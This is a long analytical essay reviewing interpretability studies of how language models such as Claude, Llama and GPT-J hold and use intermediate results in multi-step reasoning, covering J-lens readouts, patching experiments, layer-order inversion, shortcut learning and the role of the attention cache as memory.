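- **Transferring.** They took the difference between two concepts in a prompt with one set of examples, rotated it to fit a prompt with other examples, and added it there. This shifted the log-probability of one word relative to the other by about 17 at layer 44 and 10 at layer 78. A shift of 10 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

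The restoration percentages are on a log scale, which makes the recovery look a little better than it is. If corruption lowers the probability of the right word from 0.8 to 0.01, recovering 90% of the loss in log-probability raises the probability to 0.52.

Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions had much smaller effects, but this is a weak control because the edits weren't matched for size. The transfer results are more convincing because they test a prediction about which word should gain. They also came close to what Xu and colleagues got with a difference taken from the same prompt.

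This is good evidence that Llama-3.1 70B holds a concept in a consistent form across roughly half its layers, and that later layers use it. The effects were weaker in smaller models. But the subspace holds the word the model is about to output. For "animal that spins webs", that would be "spider", which is the final answer here, not an intermediate step towards working out how many legs the animal has. So the study supports the claim that the model stores a concept across layers, but doesn't show that it uses the stored concept in a second step of reasoning.

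### When copying produces the geometry

A dispute over a different task suggests that the consistent geometry would have been weak evidence without those edits.

Park and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk on the grid, in which consecutive words are always neighbours on the grid, and the model learned to predict valid next words. When they averaged the late-layer activations for each word and applied PCA, the averages formed a grid. This grid appeared shortly before accuracy rose quickly, and they concluded that the model had reorganised its representations in a way that let it do the task.

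But a model can predict the next word here without any map. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, "bird" is a valid choice when "apple" comes up again. Transformers have a well-known circuit for this, in which previous-token heads copy information about each word to the next position, and induction heads use it to retrieve what followed earlier occurrences of the current word.

Ablation supports this simpler explanation. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads, out of 1,024 in the model, greatly reduced accuracy but left the grid intact, so the grid isn't enough for the model to do the task. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads damaged both accuracy and the grid. Switching off 32 random heads had little effect on accuracy.

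The copying can also draw the grid by itself. Take three words in a row, A, B and C, with embeddings at right angles, and add to each one the average of its neighbours:

A′ = A + B

B′ = B + (A + C)/2

C′ = C + B

The cosine similarity between A′ and B′ is now 0.87, compared with 0.5 between A′ and C′. All the similarities were zero before, so mixing each word with its neighbours is enough to bring neighbours closer together. Applying the same step to 16 random vectors on the grid produces a clear grid under PCA. The geometry could therefore easily be a by-product of this mixing, although mixing doesn't explain everything, since previous-token heads are active from the start of the walk and the grid appears only after many words.

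The reverse dictionary results are less vulnerable to this objection because Xu and colleagues changed the answer by editing the subspace, whereas the evidence for the grid was that it appeared at about the right time. The model also can't get the word for a new description by copying from the examples, unless the word is among them.

### What a critic of the J-lens still has to explain

The J-lens may only find words loosely associated with the answer, and swapping them may push the output in the expected direction without changing any intermediate step. This explanation fits the two-step results on Qwen quite well and could account for much of the flag study.

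This explanation fits the Claude results less well, because swaps of intermediates took effect earlier than swaps of answers. Nanda also finds one prompt hard to explain away. In it, Claude had to judge whether things had gone well or badly, decide whether to repeat its choice or switch, and then say A or B. The decision to repeat or switch was readable at the full stop that ended the user's message, and the choice between A and B depended on it. "Switch" is neither the answer nor a likely next word, and it isn't obviously associated with A or B.

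Some of the evidence would hold even if the J-lens were badly flawed. For multi-step sums in Claude, directions made by averaging activations work in the same bands of layers as the J-lens directions. Merin's experiments used a different method, patching, on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. A critic could accept both findings and still reject the J-space as a description of where models keep intermediate results.

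The biggest gap in the evidence is for models other than Claude. Filling it would require testing an open model on two-step questions too hard to answer by simple association, with each replacement activation taken from a run on a different question. If swapping the intermediate result worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, the case for a stored intermediate would depend less on one company's models.

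## Are the steps taken in order?

A model that doubles a stored 21 must compute the 21 before the 42. To see whether Claude Opus 4.5 does this for (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues tracked the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 in the J-lens readout at the equals sign. None of the three appears in roughly the first third of the layers. They then rise in rank together until about 71% of the way through the model, where 21 reaches first place. The 42 reaches first place about eight percentage points later, and the 49 only in the final layers. The study samples layers about four percentage points apart, so the gap between 21 and 42 spans only two sampling steps, and its size is less certain than the order.

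Patching gave the same order. Adding the difference-of-means direction from 21 to another value, such as 31, made the model prefer the answer implied by the new value, but only around layer 71. The equivalent edits to 42 worked around layer 79, and those to 49 only in the last few layers. The edits to 21 had no effect in the last layers, where edits to the answer work. This is evidence that the directions don't also carry part of the answer, which they could have done because sums with larger brackets tend to have larger answers.

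The best evidence that each step uses the result of the previous one comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the two intermediate results, 21 and 42, with 63, one at a time. Replacing 42 changed the top answer to 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 changed it to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. So the model still doubled the replacement for 21, but not the replacement for 42. A direction for "doubled" was also active, and replacing it with "tripled" produced 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

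The first addition is harder to detect. Swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number had essentially no effect, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this step takes place outside the J-space, which receives only the result. However, the swaps covered only the upper half of the layers, so the model may have read the 4 and the 17 in earlier layers.

These results concern a single sum, although a few other examples look similar. When Claude had to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in later and later layers. For the question about the colour of Mars, it went from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The word "color" is the kind of answer needed, not a step towards it, and a model can work out the kind of answer before it has identified the planet.

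### Readable order and causal order

The readable order is the order in which results appear in a readout, the causal order is the order in which they affect the answer, and the order of computation is the order in which they depend on one another. The three agree in the Opus sum, but they can differ in several ways.

A final answer can become readable early because it is a likely guess. If most sums of this form had answers near 50, 49 could rank highly before the model had added anything. A model can also use a result before any readout shows it, if the result is in a form the readout can't decode.

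The apparent order of the steps also depends on which token is examined. The model could compute 21 at the closing bracket in layer 20 and copy it to the equals sign only in layer 50. Someone who looked only at the equals sign would place the computation of 21 thirty layers too late, and might find 42 there before 21.

Causal order is more reliable, but the depth at which edits to a value stop working shows when the model last uses it, which may be long after the model computed it. An edit to the 21 works only from the layer where the model writes the 21 until the layer where it last reads it. An earlier edit fails because the model will still write the true value, and a later one fails because the model no longer reads it. Two results can also matter at different depths without either depending on the other. In (4 + 17) * (2 + 7), a model might finish the 21 before the 9, though it could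 compute them in either order. The swaps that produced 70 and 133 are more convincing than the depths alone because they show what the model does with each value.

### Answers that appear before the steps

Studies have found that the steps are less clearly ordered for factual questions than for arithmetic. Researchers call each lookup a hop, so "the continent of the country where the author of *Hamlet* was born" has three hops, from *Hamlet* to Shakespeare to England to Europe.

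An early explanation for failures on such questions was that models take the hops in order but identify the intermediate too late for the remaining layers to look up the next fact. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) is usually interpreted as support for this, because it improved performance on multi-hop questions by copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones. For example, if layers 10 to 20 look up continents but "England" only appears in layer 25, copying it back to an earlier layer lets those layers use it.

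The results in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) fit this account. Models reliably combined two facts when the second hop was within the training distribution but failed when it was outside, even though they knew both facts. The paper suggests running the same layers repeatedly, so that a fact the model can use in its first step is also available in its second.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether the hops come in order. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B, two fairly small models, on questions with two to four hops. For this analysis they kept only questions where the model knew every component fact and answered correctly. They read the activations with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a prompt made of short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and lets the model describe what the activation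 represents. They recorded the earliest layer at which the description named each entity.

In the table, "subject" means the entity the question starts from (*Hamlet* in the example). The last column gives the share of questions whose final answer became readable in an earlier layer than the first intermediate did.

| Model | Hops | First intermediate, read at the subject | Final answer, read at the last token | Answer readable first |
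|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | layer 4.4 | layer 8.4 | – |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | layer 3.6 | layer 5.1 | – |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | layer 5.4 | layer 9.5 | – |
| Llama 3-8B | 2 | layer 4.6 | layer 10.1 | 37.2% |
| Llama 3-8B | 3 | layer 4.1 | layer 4.6 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3-8B | 4 | layer 5.6 | layer 4.2 | 69.8% |

For Llama's four-hop questions, the answer becomes readable before the first intermediate on average, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. At the last token, the order is completely reversed. The four entities, from the first intermediate to the final answer, appear on average at layers 19.4, 13.2, 6.1 and 4.2. Liu and colleagues say there is no inversion for two-hop questions. This is true of the averages, but the answer still came first in over a third of the individual cases. (These percentages cover only questions where both entities were readable, which was 258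 of the 609 two-hop questions.)

Their explanation is that early MLP layers recall many related facts at once, and that attention in later layers extracts what the answer needs. The recall happens across layers and also across tokens, so the words of the question can bring up a likely answer before the model has identified the intermediates. They write the probability of the answer eₙ, given the question x, as

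P(eₙ | x) ≈ P(hop | x) · p₁p₂…pₙ + P(direct | x) · P(eₙ | direct, x) + other paths

where "hop" is the path that takes the hops in order, pᵢ is the probability of recalling entity i from the one before it, and "direct" is the path that goes straight to the answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hop path has a weight of 0.8 and each hop succeeds with probability 0.7, while the direct path has a weight of 0.2 and is right half the time. For two hops, the probability of a correct answer is 0.8 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.39 + 0.10, so direct recall contributes about a fifth of it. For four hops, the probability is about 0.19 + 0.10, and direct recall contributes about a third. With a better model that gets each hop right with probability 0.95, direct recall contributes 13% at four hops. Direct recall should therefore matter most for weak models and questions with many hops. Liu and colleagues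 don't estimate any of these quantities, so the formula describes their view without testing it.

They did test whether the early activations matter. They added noise to the subject's embedding, then copied single activations from this damaged run into a normal one and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early activations at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, and the difference grew with more hops. In Llama, early activations at the last few tokens mattered much less than those at the subject.

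This counts against the claim that models skip the steps, because Llama shows the clearest inversion. Its early answers may be mostly by-products, and some may not be answers to the question at all. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy and often mentions common entities such as countries, which can match the right entity by chance. When they kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the questions, the gap for Llama's four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2, or to 0.8 when they filtered each question separately. The inversion is good evidence that the order in which intermediate and final answers become readable is a poor guide to how a model reached its answer, but much weaker evidence that the model didn't use the intermediate answers.

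### Several candidates at once

A model could also take the steps in order without settling on one result at each step. Shalev and colleagues found that possible intermediate answers become more active after the middle layers, and then fade as the possible final answers become more active. They model the second step as

a₂ = Q₂a₁

where a₁ lists the activity of every possible intermediate, a₂ does the same for the final answers, and the matrix Q₂ depends only on what the second hop asks. For one set of questions, about the international calling codes of celebrities' birthplaces, a₁ has 117 countries and a₂ has the first digits 1 to 9. Fitted to layer 25 of Llama-2-13B, this model explained 86% of the variance in the scores of the digits.

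Under this account, the most active intermediate may not determine the answer. Suppose the activity is 2.5 for the United States (+1), 2 for France (+33) and 1.5 for Spain (+34), and Q₂ adds up the activity of countries whose codes share a first digit. The digit 3 then gets 3.5 and the digit 1 gets 2.5, so the model answers 3. A model that first settled on the most likely country would answer 1. Questions of this kind could show which way a model works, though the existing evidence is correlational. If the account is right, replacing one item in working memory may not be enough to change the answer, because the other candidates still contribute to it.

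### Steps in a fixed format

It is easier to rule out recall in models trained from scratch on artificial problems. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model to answer problems such as "a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d, c?" without writing any steps. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so results wrapped around to stay between 0 and 22.

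When every step followed directly from the one before, the model learned to solve problems with up to five steps perfectly. It also got 99% right with six steps and nearly 90% with seven, although its training included no problems that long. Patching showed that the effect of the first number moved to later positions in later layers. Lin and colleagues then changed the numbers in the first two steps, either altering the result of the second step or leaving it the same. When the result stayed the same, patching had little effect from the third step onwards, so the model evidently passed on the result rather than the numbers used to compute it. Each step took up six tokens, and the model failed completely when they stopped each token from attending further back than six tokens. Accuracy recovered rapidly once tokens could attend far enough back to reach the previous result.

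This is probably the clearest demonstration that a transformer can store the result of one step and use it in the next. But the task was easy, because the variable in each step always referred to the step before, so the model didn't have to find the right one among several earlier results.

When Lin and colleagues shuffled the equations in training, accuracy fell to about 40% on five-step problems, and it made little difference whether the test problems were in order. Most of the errors were on problems that subtract a variable. For "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", a model can ignore the variables and chain the numbers, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is right. For "a=6+2, b=9−a, c=4+b", the same shortcut gives 6 + 2 − 9 + 4 = 3, but the answer is 5. The table gives the accuracy of the model trained on shuffled problems, tested on problems in the normal order.

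| Steps | No subtracted variables | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

On five-step problems with two or more subtracted variables, the model's accuracy is close to the roughly 4% expected from guessing, so it has learned nothing useful for them. Subtracted variables barely reduced the accuracy of the model trained on ordered problems, even with seven steps.

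Four large models from 2024 had the same weakness when they had to answer immediately. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from zero to two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. The number of steps a model can handle may therefore be weak evidence of serial reasoning, because on a nine-step problem the model may be adding ten numbers in parallel.

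Lin and colleagues conclude that these models rely on shortcuts instead of stepwise reasoning. The pattern of errors supports this, but a model could pass their test without going step by step. Since 4 + (9 − (6 + 2)) equals 4 + 9 − 6 − 2, it could flip the signs of 6 and 2 and add the four numbers in any order. Opus could likewise have multiplied out the bracket in the sum it solved, but the patching shows that it didn't.

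### How many steps fit?

Llama 3-8B often fails to combine facts that it can recall individually. When it could recall every component fact, it answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of both three-hop and four-hop questions correctly, according to Liu and colleagues' counts. For GPT-J, the figures were 44%, 27% and 19%.

Early in 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested newer models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. If accuracy fell by the same proportion with each further hop, Gemini would get about 19% of four-hop questions right and Opus 4 less than 2%. Opus 4 also did better than Opus 4.5, the model that took the steps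 of a sum in order, so that ability doesn't seem to carry over to chains of facts.

The ability also appears late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the model has to follow one link in the prompt and then retrieve a birth year, with a one in three chance of guessing correctly. Of the models tested, only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did clearly better than chance. They scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over chance disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

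### Which tasks favour which route?

A model can most easily answer by recall when the start and end of a chain often occur together. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer "the United States" only because it associates her with that country. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions where the first entity and the answer might have appeared together in training.

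Invented facts are a stricter test. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after training on invented facts, failed to answer questions that combined two of them but could answer questions that combined one with a real fact. The models can't have memorised those answers, so their success is strong evidence that models sometimes work through an intermediate step. Their failure with two invented facts suggests that whether they can do this depends on how well, or in what form, they have learned each fact.

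Parallel work helps when a problem divides into independent parts or when the order of operations doesn't matter. When Redwood Research gave Opus 4.5 filler text such as "1 2 3" before it answered easy competition maths problems, its accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. The filler contains no intermediate results, and the extra positions don't add layers, so the gain probably comes from more parallel work rather than a longer chain of steps.

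The case for a sequence is strongest where neither alternative would help a model much, for example when each operation changes the input to the next and the particular numbers are unlikely to have come up in training. Arithmetic with brackets often meets both conditions, which may be why the clearest ordered trace comes from an arithmetic problem. A chain of well-known facts is often likely to have come up in training, so a correct answer is poor evidence that the model went through the intermediate steps at all.

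## How much is held, and which tasks need it?

While a model doubles the 21 in (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, it has to keep track of very little else, perhaps only the 7 it will add next. A problem that compares several running totals would require it to track more. Gurnee and colleagues used two methods to measure how many items Claude's J-space holds at once. One gave about 25 and the other gave one or two.

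### Twenty-five directions

The 25 is a count of J-lens directions, which Gurnee and colleagues call occupancy. Each direction added to the approximation of an activation improves it a little, but random directions would too, because among enough of them some will point roughly the right way by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 100,000 random directions accounts for nearly 0.5% of an activation's squared length, about twenty times the average. The researchers therefore ran the same procedure on an equally large set of random directions, and stopped counting once the next J-lens direction improved the approximation less than the next random one. For example, if the 25th J-lens direction added 0.42% against 0.40% for its random counterpart, and the 26th added 0.39% against 0.40%, the occupancy would be 25.

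Occupancy was near zero in the first third of the layers and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the band where J-lens readouts are meaningful, though the number varied with context. Together, these directions accounted for at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions achieved. Much of the rest of the activation seems to be bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues found that at most about 15% of a sparse autoencoder's features, excluding those that simply trigger the next token, aligned with the J-space. Typical features outside it marked the loop variable in a countdown loop or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

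A small share of the variance can still produce most of the effect on the answer. For an intermediate answer that the model does not write out, such as China, the J-space part of the difference-of-means direction accounts for only 10–15% of the direction's variance. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped that part in 90 two-step questions, the final answer changed as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they clamped the relevant J-space coordinates.

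### Six words or one category

Several directions can belong to one idea. For example, after Claude read just the word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". To get closer to counting ideas, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer in the band.

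When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were present at a time, counting across all layers. This number stayed flat as the list went on because older words dropped out. Only one or two were present at a single layer, and this lower figure is probably the better estimate of how much the model holds at one time. If successive layers act as steps in time, as they do when 42 appears in a later layer than 21, the count across all layers includes words that were active at different moments.

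Lists from a single category gave a very different result. Within the first few items, nearly all 80 words were present in the readout, including words the model hadn't read yet. (A top 25 can't contain 80 words, so this total combines several layers.) Such a readout would be useless as a record of the list, since it doesn't distinguish the animals that have appeared from those that haven't. Gurnee and colleagues sensibly conclude that the model represents the category, which the lens shows as individual words.

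New categories quickly displaced old ones. When eight colours followed eight animals, colour words dominated the readout after the first colour. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category cleared within a few words of the next one starting. Within a block, words stayed present long after the model had read them, so the change of topic cleared them, not the number of tokens since. Working memory needs this kind of replacement, although here the new content came from the text, not from a step of reasoning.

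These counts measure what is active while the model reads, which may be well below what it could hold if a task required it. People rehearse words when they expect a memory test, but Claude's task included no such test, and every word remained available in the cache.

### Two tasks at once

In another experiment, Claude was instructed to hold two things in mind deliberately while copying an unrelated sentence. These were either citrus fruits and farm animals, or citrus fruits and the value of 3² − 2. Gurnee and colleagues checked how often, when one of the two was in the top ten of the readout at a token, the other was there as well. They compared this with the rate expected if the two had no effect on each other, which they estimated from prompts that gave only one instruction.

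| Held together | Other one also present | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and an arithmetic answer | 9% | 29% |

Two concepts appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict, but a concept and a calculation mostly appeared at different tokens. In one example, fruit filled the readout at the token "ook" in "crookedly", and the calculation's answer, seven, appeared at the later word "on".

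The arithmetic answer reached the lens's top five somewhere in the sentence in 95% of trials when arithmetic was the only task, and in 72% when Claude also had a concept to hold. The paper is inconsistent about how serious this drop is. Its main text says the model has difficulty combining the two tasks, while its appendix says that keeping them to separate tokens causes little overall loss. Claude never had to give the answer, so the percentages measure only how often it appeared in the readout. The model might have worked out the answer without the lens ranking it highly, so the result may not be the moderate drop in performance that Dehaene and Naccache describe.

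Each position has its own residual stream, so a model copying a long sentence has many places to work on a second task. It has fewer when it must answer a short question immediately, so competition between the tasks might matter more in that case.

### Comparison with people

Dehaene and Naccache compare the 25 active concepts with the three or four items in typical estimates of human working memory. They suspect that the lens inflates the number for Claude because it breaks one object or scene into many related words. They think the contents may be best understood as a single "state of mind" or context, a term they take from Baars, rather than as dozens of separate items.

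The word lists, which Anthropic added after Dehaene and Naccache had written their first draft, mostly support this, since each category entered and left as a whole. The experiment with two concepts fits less well, because fruit and farm animals appeared at the same tokens with little sign of competition. Counting "the things I have to think about" as a single context would accommodate that result, but it would also allow almost any combination to qualify.

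The numbers aren't really comparable. The human estimates come from what people can recall or recognise shortly afterwards, while the figures for Claude count directions or words that stand out from noise. For serial reasoning, it would be more useful to know how many values a model can keep apart and still use correctly. One could test this with problems that need three, four or five unrelated totals at the end, swapping each total in turn and checking that only the calculations that depend on it change. The word lists can't be used to measure this, because a category that activates all its members doesn't preserve any particular one.

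### Naming Spanish and writing Spanish

Only some tasks depend on the store. The swap of "Spanish" for "French" came from a test that Gurnee and colleagues ran on eight passages, with four kinds of task. When Claude had to name the language or use it to work out something else, its answer followed the swap nearly every time. Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, for example, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The swap had almost no effect when Claude continued the text or judged whether the passage changed language partway through. Claude still noticed a French sentence in a Spanish passage, although the edit should have made the two languages look alike.

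*J-Space* interprets this as two routes for the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for report and flexible reasoning, and says the swap disrupts only the second. That is the natural reading, but Gurnee and colleagues describe the edit as covering the question tokens, which may leave out the passage itself. If so, the model could continue in Spanish by attending to the unedited passage. The result would then show only that writing Spanish doesn't depend on the edited copy, not that it doesn't depend on the J-space.

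### Counting characters

A second experiment used the length of a line of text. To break lines in the right place, a model must keep some track of how many characters it has written. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eleven passages with lines of regular length and set three tasks:

- **Continue the text.** Claude broke its lines at about the right place, but number words were essentially absent from the readouts.
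- **Give the line length.** In one example, Claude answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readouts at twenty positions. Replacing each number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties changed the answer to 65. (An exact replacement would have given 66.)
- **Give the first letter of the line length.** Claude answered F, for "forty". Numbers appeared at even more positions, although it never wrote one, and the same swap changed the answer to S.

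The third task is most like serial reasoning, because the model has to find the number and then do something else with it. The number also appeared most often in this task, as one would expect if the J-space stores results for a further step.

The same swap didn't move the line breaks when Claude continued the text, but this is only weak evidence that line-breaking bypasses the J-space. If both directions are nearly inactive, swapping them hardly changes the activation. The evidence is mainly that numbers are absent from the readouts. The model must represent the count somewhere, since it breaks the lines correctly, but evidently in a form that the J-lens doesn't show.

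Grammar gave similar results. When Claude had to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it chose one, but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When Claude was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

### Deleting the ten strongest directions

To test many abilities at once, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position in Claude Sonnet 4.5, over a narrow, medium or wide range of layers. They exempted any token among the ten most likely outputs of the unedited run, so that they wouldn't simply delete the answer. Accuracy on two-step factual questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero with the wide range. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less. When they did change, the model usually stayed fluent but lost something it had inferred from the context,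 such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

They then tried fourteen tasks. Two used the same school maths problems, one with written working and one without, and performance fell much less with written working. The table shows the other twelve tasks, with an unedited smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for reference.

| Task | Where the answer comes from | Effect of the deletion |
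|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Listed options | Little or none |
| Odd one out | Listed options | Little or none |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | A phrase in the passage | Little or none |
| Sentiment | A few labels | Little or none |
| Acceptability of sentences (CoLA) | Two labels | Little or none |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | The model must produce it | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Two-step questions | The model must produce it | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
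| Analogies | The model must produce it | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Decoding a Caesar cipher | The model must produce it | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Summaries | The model must produce it | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation | The model must produce it | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Sonnets | The model must produce it | Well below Haiku 4.5 |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without the J-space, Claude can still parse and classify text but can't form an abstract picture of the context and write something that depends on it. The middle column suggests another explanation. In all five tasks that survived, the prompt supplied the answer or the model chose from a few labels, while in all seven that failed, the model had to produce the answer itself. Their account doesn't easily explain why trivia failed, because trivia mostly needs one step of recall, which they elsewhere class as automatic. Exam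 questions also draw heavily on recall, and they survived.

The deletion method might contribute to this pattern, because it protects likely next tokens but not words the model plans to write later. When Claude completes a couplet whose first line ends in "night", the planned rhyme "fight" is already in the J-space at the start of the second line. Deleting it would damage the poem by removing part of the planned output, whether or not the model was using the J-space to reason. Something similar could happen in a translation or a summary.

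### Do the spared tasks need no memory?

Hard tasks may simply be more fragile. If damage leaves each word or choice correct with a probability of 97%, a model that only has to pick a label is right 97% of the time, but one that has to produce fifty correct words in a row is right only 22% of the time. Length can't be the whole explanation, because performance on the two-step questions collapsed even though their answers are very short, and written maths solutions held up better than direct answers despite their length. But damage can also more easily change an answer that only narrowly beats the alternatives, and answers that take two steps may often be of this kind.

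Random edits of the same size would help settle this. Gurnee and colleagues ran a control with random directions for the two-step questions and for ordinary text, but they don't describe one for the fourteen tasks.

A smaller experiment controls for fragility better. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that imply something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Claude had to name either the country described or a different one. They used 63 items on which it did both reliably. Deleting the direction for France in the early part of the band (38–54% of the model's depth) barely affected Claude's ability to name the country described, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. An edit of the same size to the direction for another country had a much smaller effect. Deleting the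 France direction in the late part of the band (75–92%) made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction. General damage wouldn't easily explain these opposite effects on the avoidance task at different depths. Later layers seem to use the early copy of "France" to determine what to avoid.

A task that survives the deletion might still depend on working memory, because the deletion removes only ten directions when about 25 are typically active. It can also miss content that the J-lens doesn't cover. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answered "Russian", and replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in its activations changed the answer to "German". This worked with directions from the template lens, which covers whole words, but not when only the first tokens of the two names were swapped. Deleting J-lens directions could therefore leave the representation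 of the composer intact.

Numbers are a more worrying gap for arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in simple prompts, such as "the capital of France is". The answer changed as intended in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. After most of the failed swaps, Claude still gave the right answer for the original item. Either it handles these small numbers outside the J-space, or it uses directions that the J-lens doesn't match. For either reason, Claude could still do a task with numbers after the deletion. The J-lens doesn't miss all numbers, though, because the swaps of 21 and 42 in the longer sum did work.

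A task that survives the deletion may also get what it needs from the cache. The model can answer a question about a passage by looking up the relevant phrase again, without holding it in the J-space. Picking the odd one out is harder to explain this way, because the model presumably needs to work out what the other words have in common. The word lists show that a shared category enters the J-space, yet this task survived the deletion. The model may hold the category there without using it, as it does with "Spanish" when Claude continues a Spanish text.

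Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could define automatic processing in a language model. But then the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true by definition. To test that claim, one would need to say beforehand which tasks are automatic. Their best criterion is that the model uses the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt asks for, as in the question about the first letter of the line length. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will use it.

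## Is content kept from token to token or looked up again?

When Claude answers a question about a passage, it can look up the relevant phrase instead of keeping it active from token to token. It can also look up results it has computed, such as a 21 computed at the closing bracket of (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, because the cache keeps them available to every later position. A transformer therefore has little need to keep anything active between tokens, unlike a person, who soon forgets a number after they stop attending to it.

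The most serious objection to calling a subspace "memory" is that its contents don't carry over directly from one token to the next. At each new position, the residual stream starts again from the new token's embedding, so whatever a subspace contains at one position lasts at most until the top layer. If the 21 is still available ten tokens later, attention must have brought it there from the cache, so the cache stored it over that interval. Most other objections are about whether the 21 is really in the subspace or whether anything reads it, but this one applies even if both are true.

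Gurnee and colleagues write that attention can retrieve any earlier representation, provided an earlier layer computed it, and that this "relieves the language model's workspace of the need to maintain and propagate state". They expect the contents of the J-space to change more abruptly from token to token than human working memory changes over time. Dehaene and Naccache add that all past tokens, however distant, are equally available to Claude's attention, so Claude's sense of time is probably very different from an animal's.

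### Keeping costs a layer per hop

A transformer can keep content active across tokens only if each position copies it from the one before, and each copy takes at least one layer. Suppose a 60-layer model finishes computing a result in layer 20. The next token can have the result from layer 21, the one after that from layer 22, and the fortieth from layer 60, when no layers are left to use it. A direct lookup takes one layer at any distance. This relay can reach further by skipping tokens, but then it starts to resemble a series of lookups.

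If each token copies the 21 from the token before it, this relay should also be recognisable, because the layer where the 21 first appears would rise from token to token. If the 21 first appears in layer 23 at every token, no token can have copied it from the previous token's readable version, because layer 23 can only read what the previous token held after layer 22. Each token must have fetched the 21 from a common source, computed it again, or copied it in a form that the readout misses.

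### The cache and silent storage

The closest equivalent in the brain is activity-silent storage, in which temporary changes to the connections between neurons preserve an item. Gurnee and colleagues mention a known mathematical relationship between this and attention, and a simple version takes only a few lines. Give each item a key k and a value v, and store it by adding the product vkᵀ to a matrix of connections M. A cue q then retrieves

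Mq = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + …

which is attention without the step that turns the dot products into weights that sum to one. If the value 21 has the key (1, 0) and 42 has the key (0, 1), the cue (1, 0) retrieves 21 × 1 + 42 × 0 = 21.

The matrix M and a transformer's cache differ in capacity. M has a fixed size, so items interfere. Adding a third item with the value 10 and the key (0.6, 0.8) changes the result for the same cue from 21 to 27. A transformer's cache gains a separate entry for every token, and attention can put nearly all its weight on one of them. Gurnee and colleagues describe this store as lossless and think models probably rely on it far more than people rely on silent storage. Even with exact entries, a lookup can go wrong if the query matches the wrong key.

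### Holding a thought while copying

The most direct evidence that Claude can keep content active comes from experiments in which it copied a sentence while thinking about something unrelated. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, the top J-lens readout partway through the copied word "crookedly" was "orange" across a range of layers, with "lemon" sometimes ranked close behind. Other layers showed words for the mental act, such as "thinking" and "imagine". Without an instruction to think about them, the target concepts almost never appeared, so the copied sentence wasn't their source.

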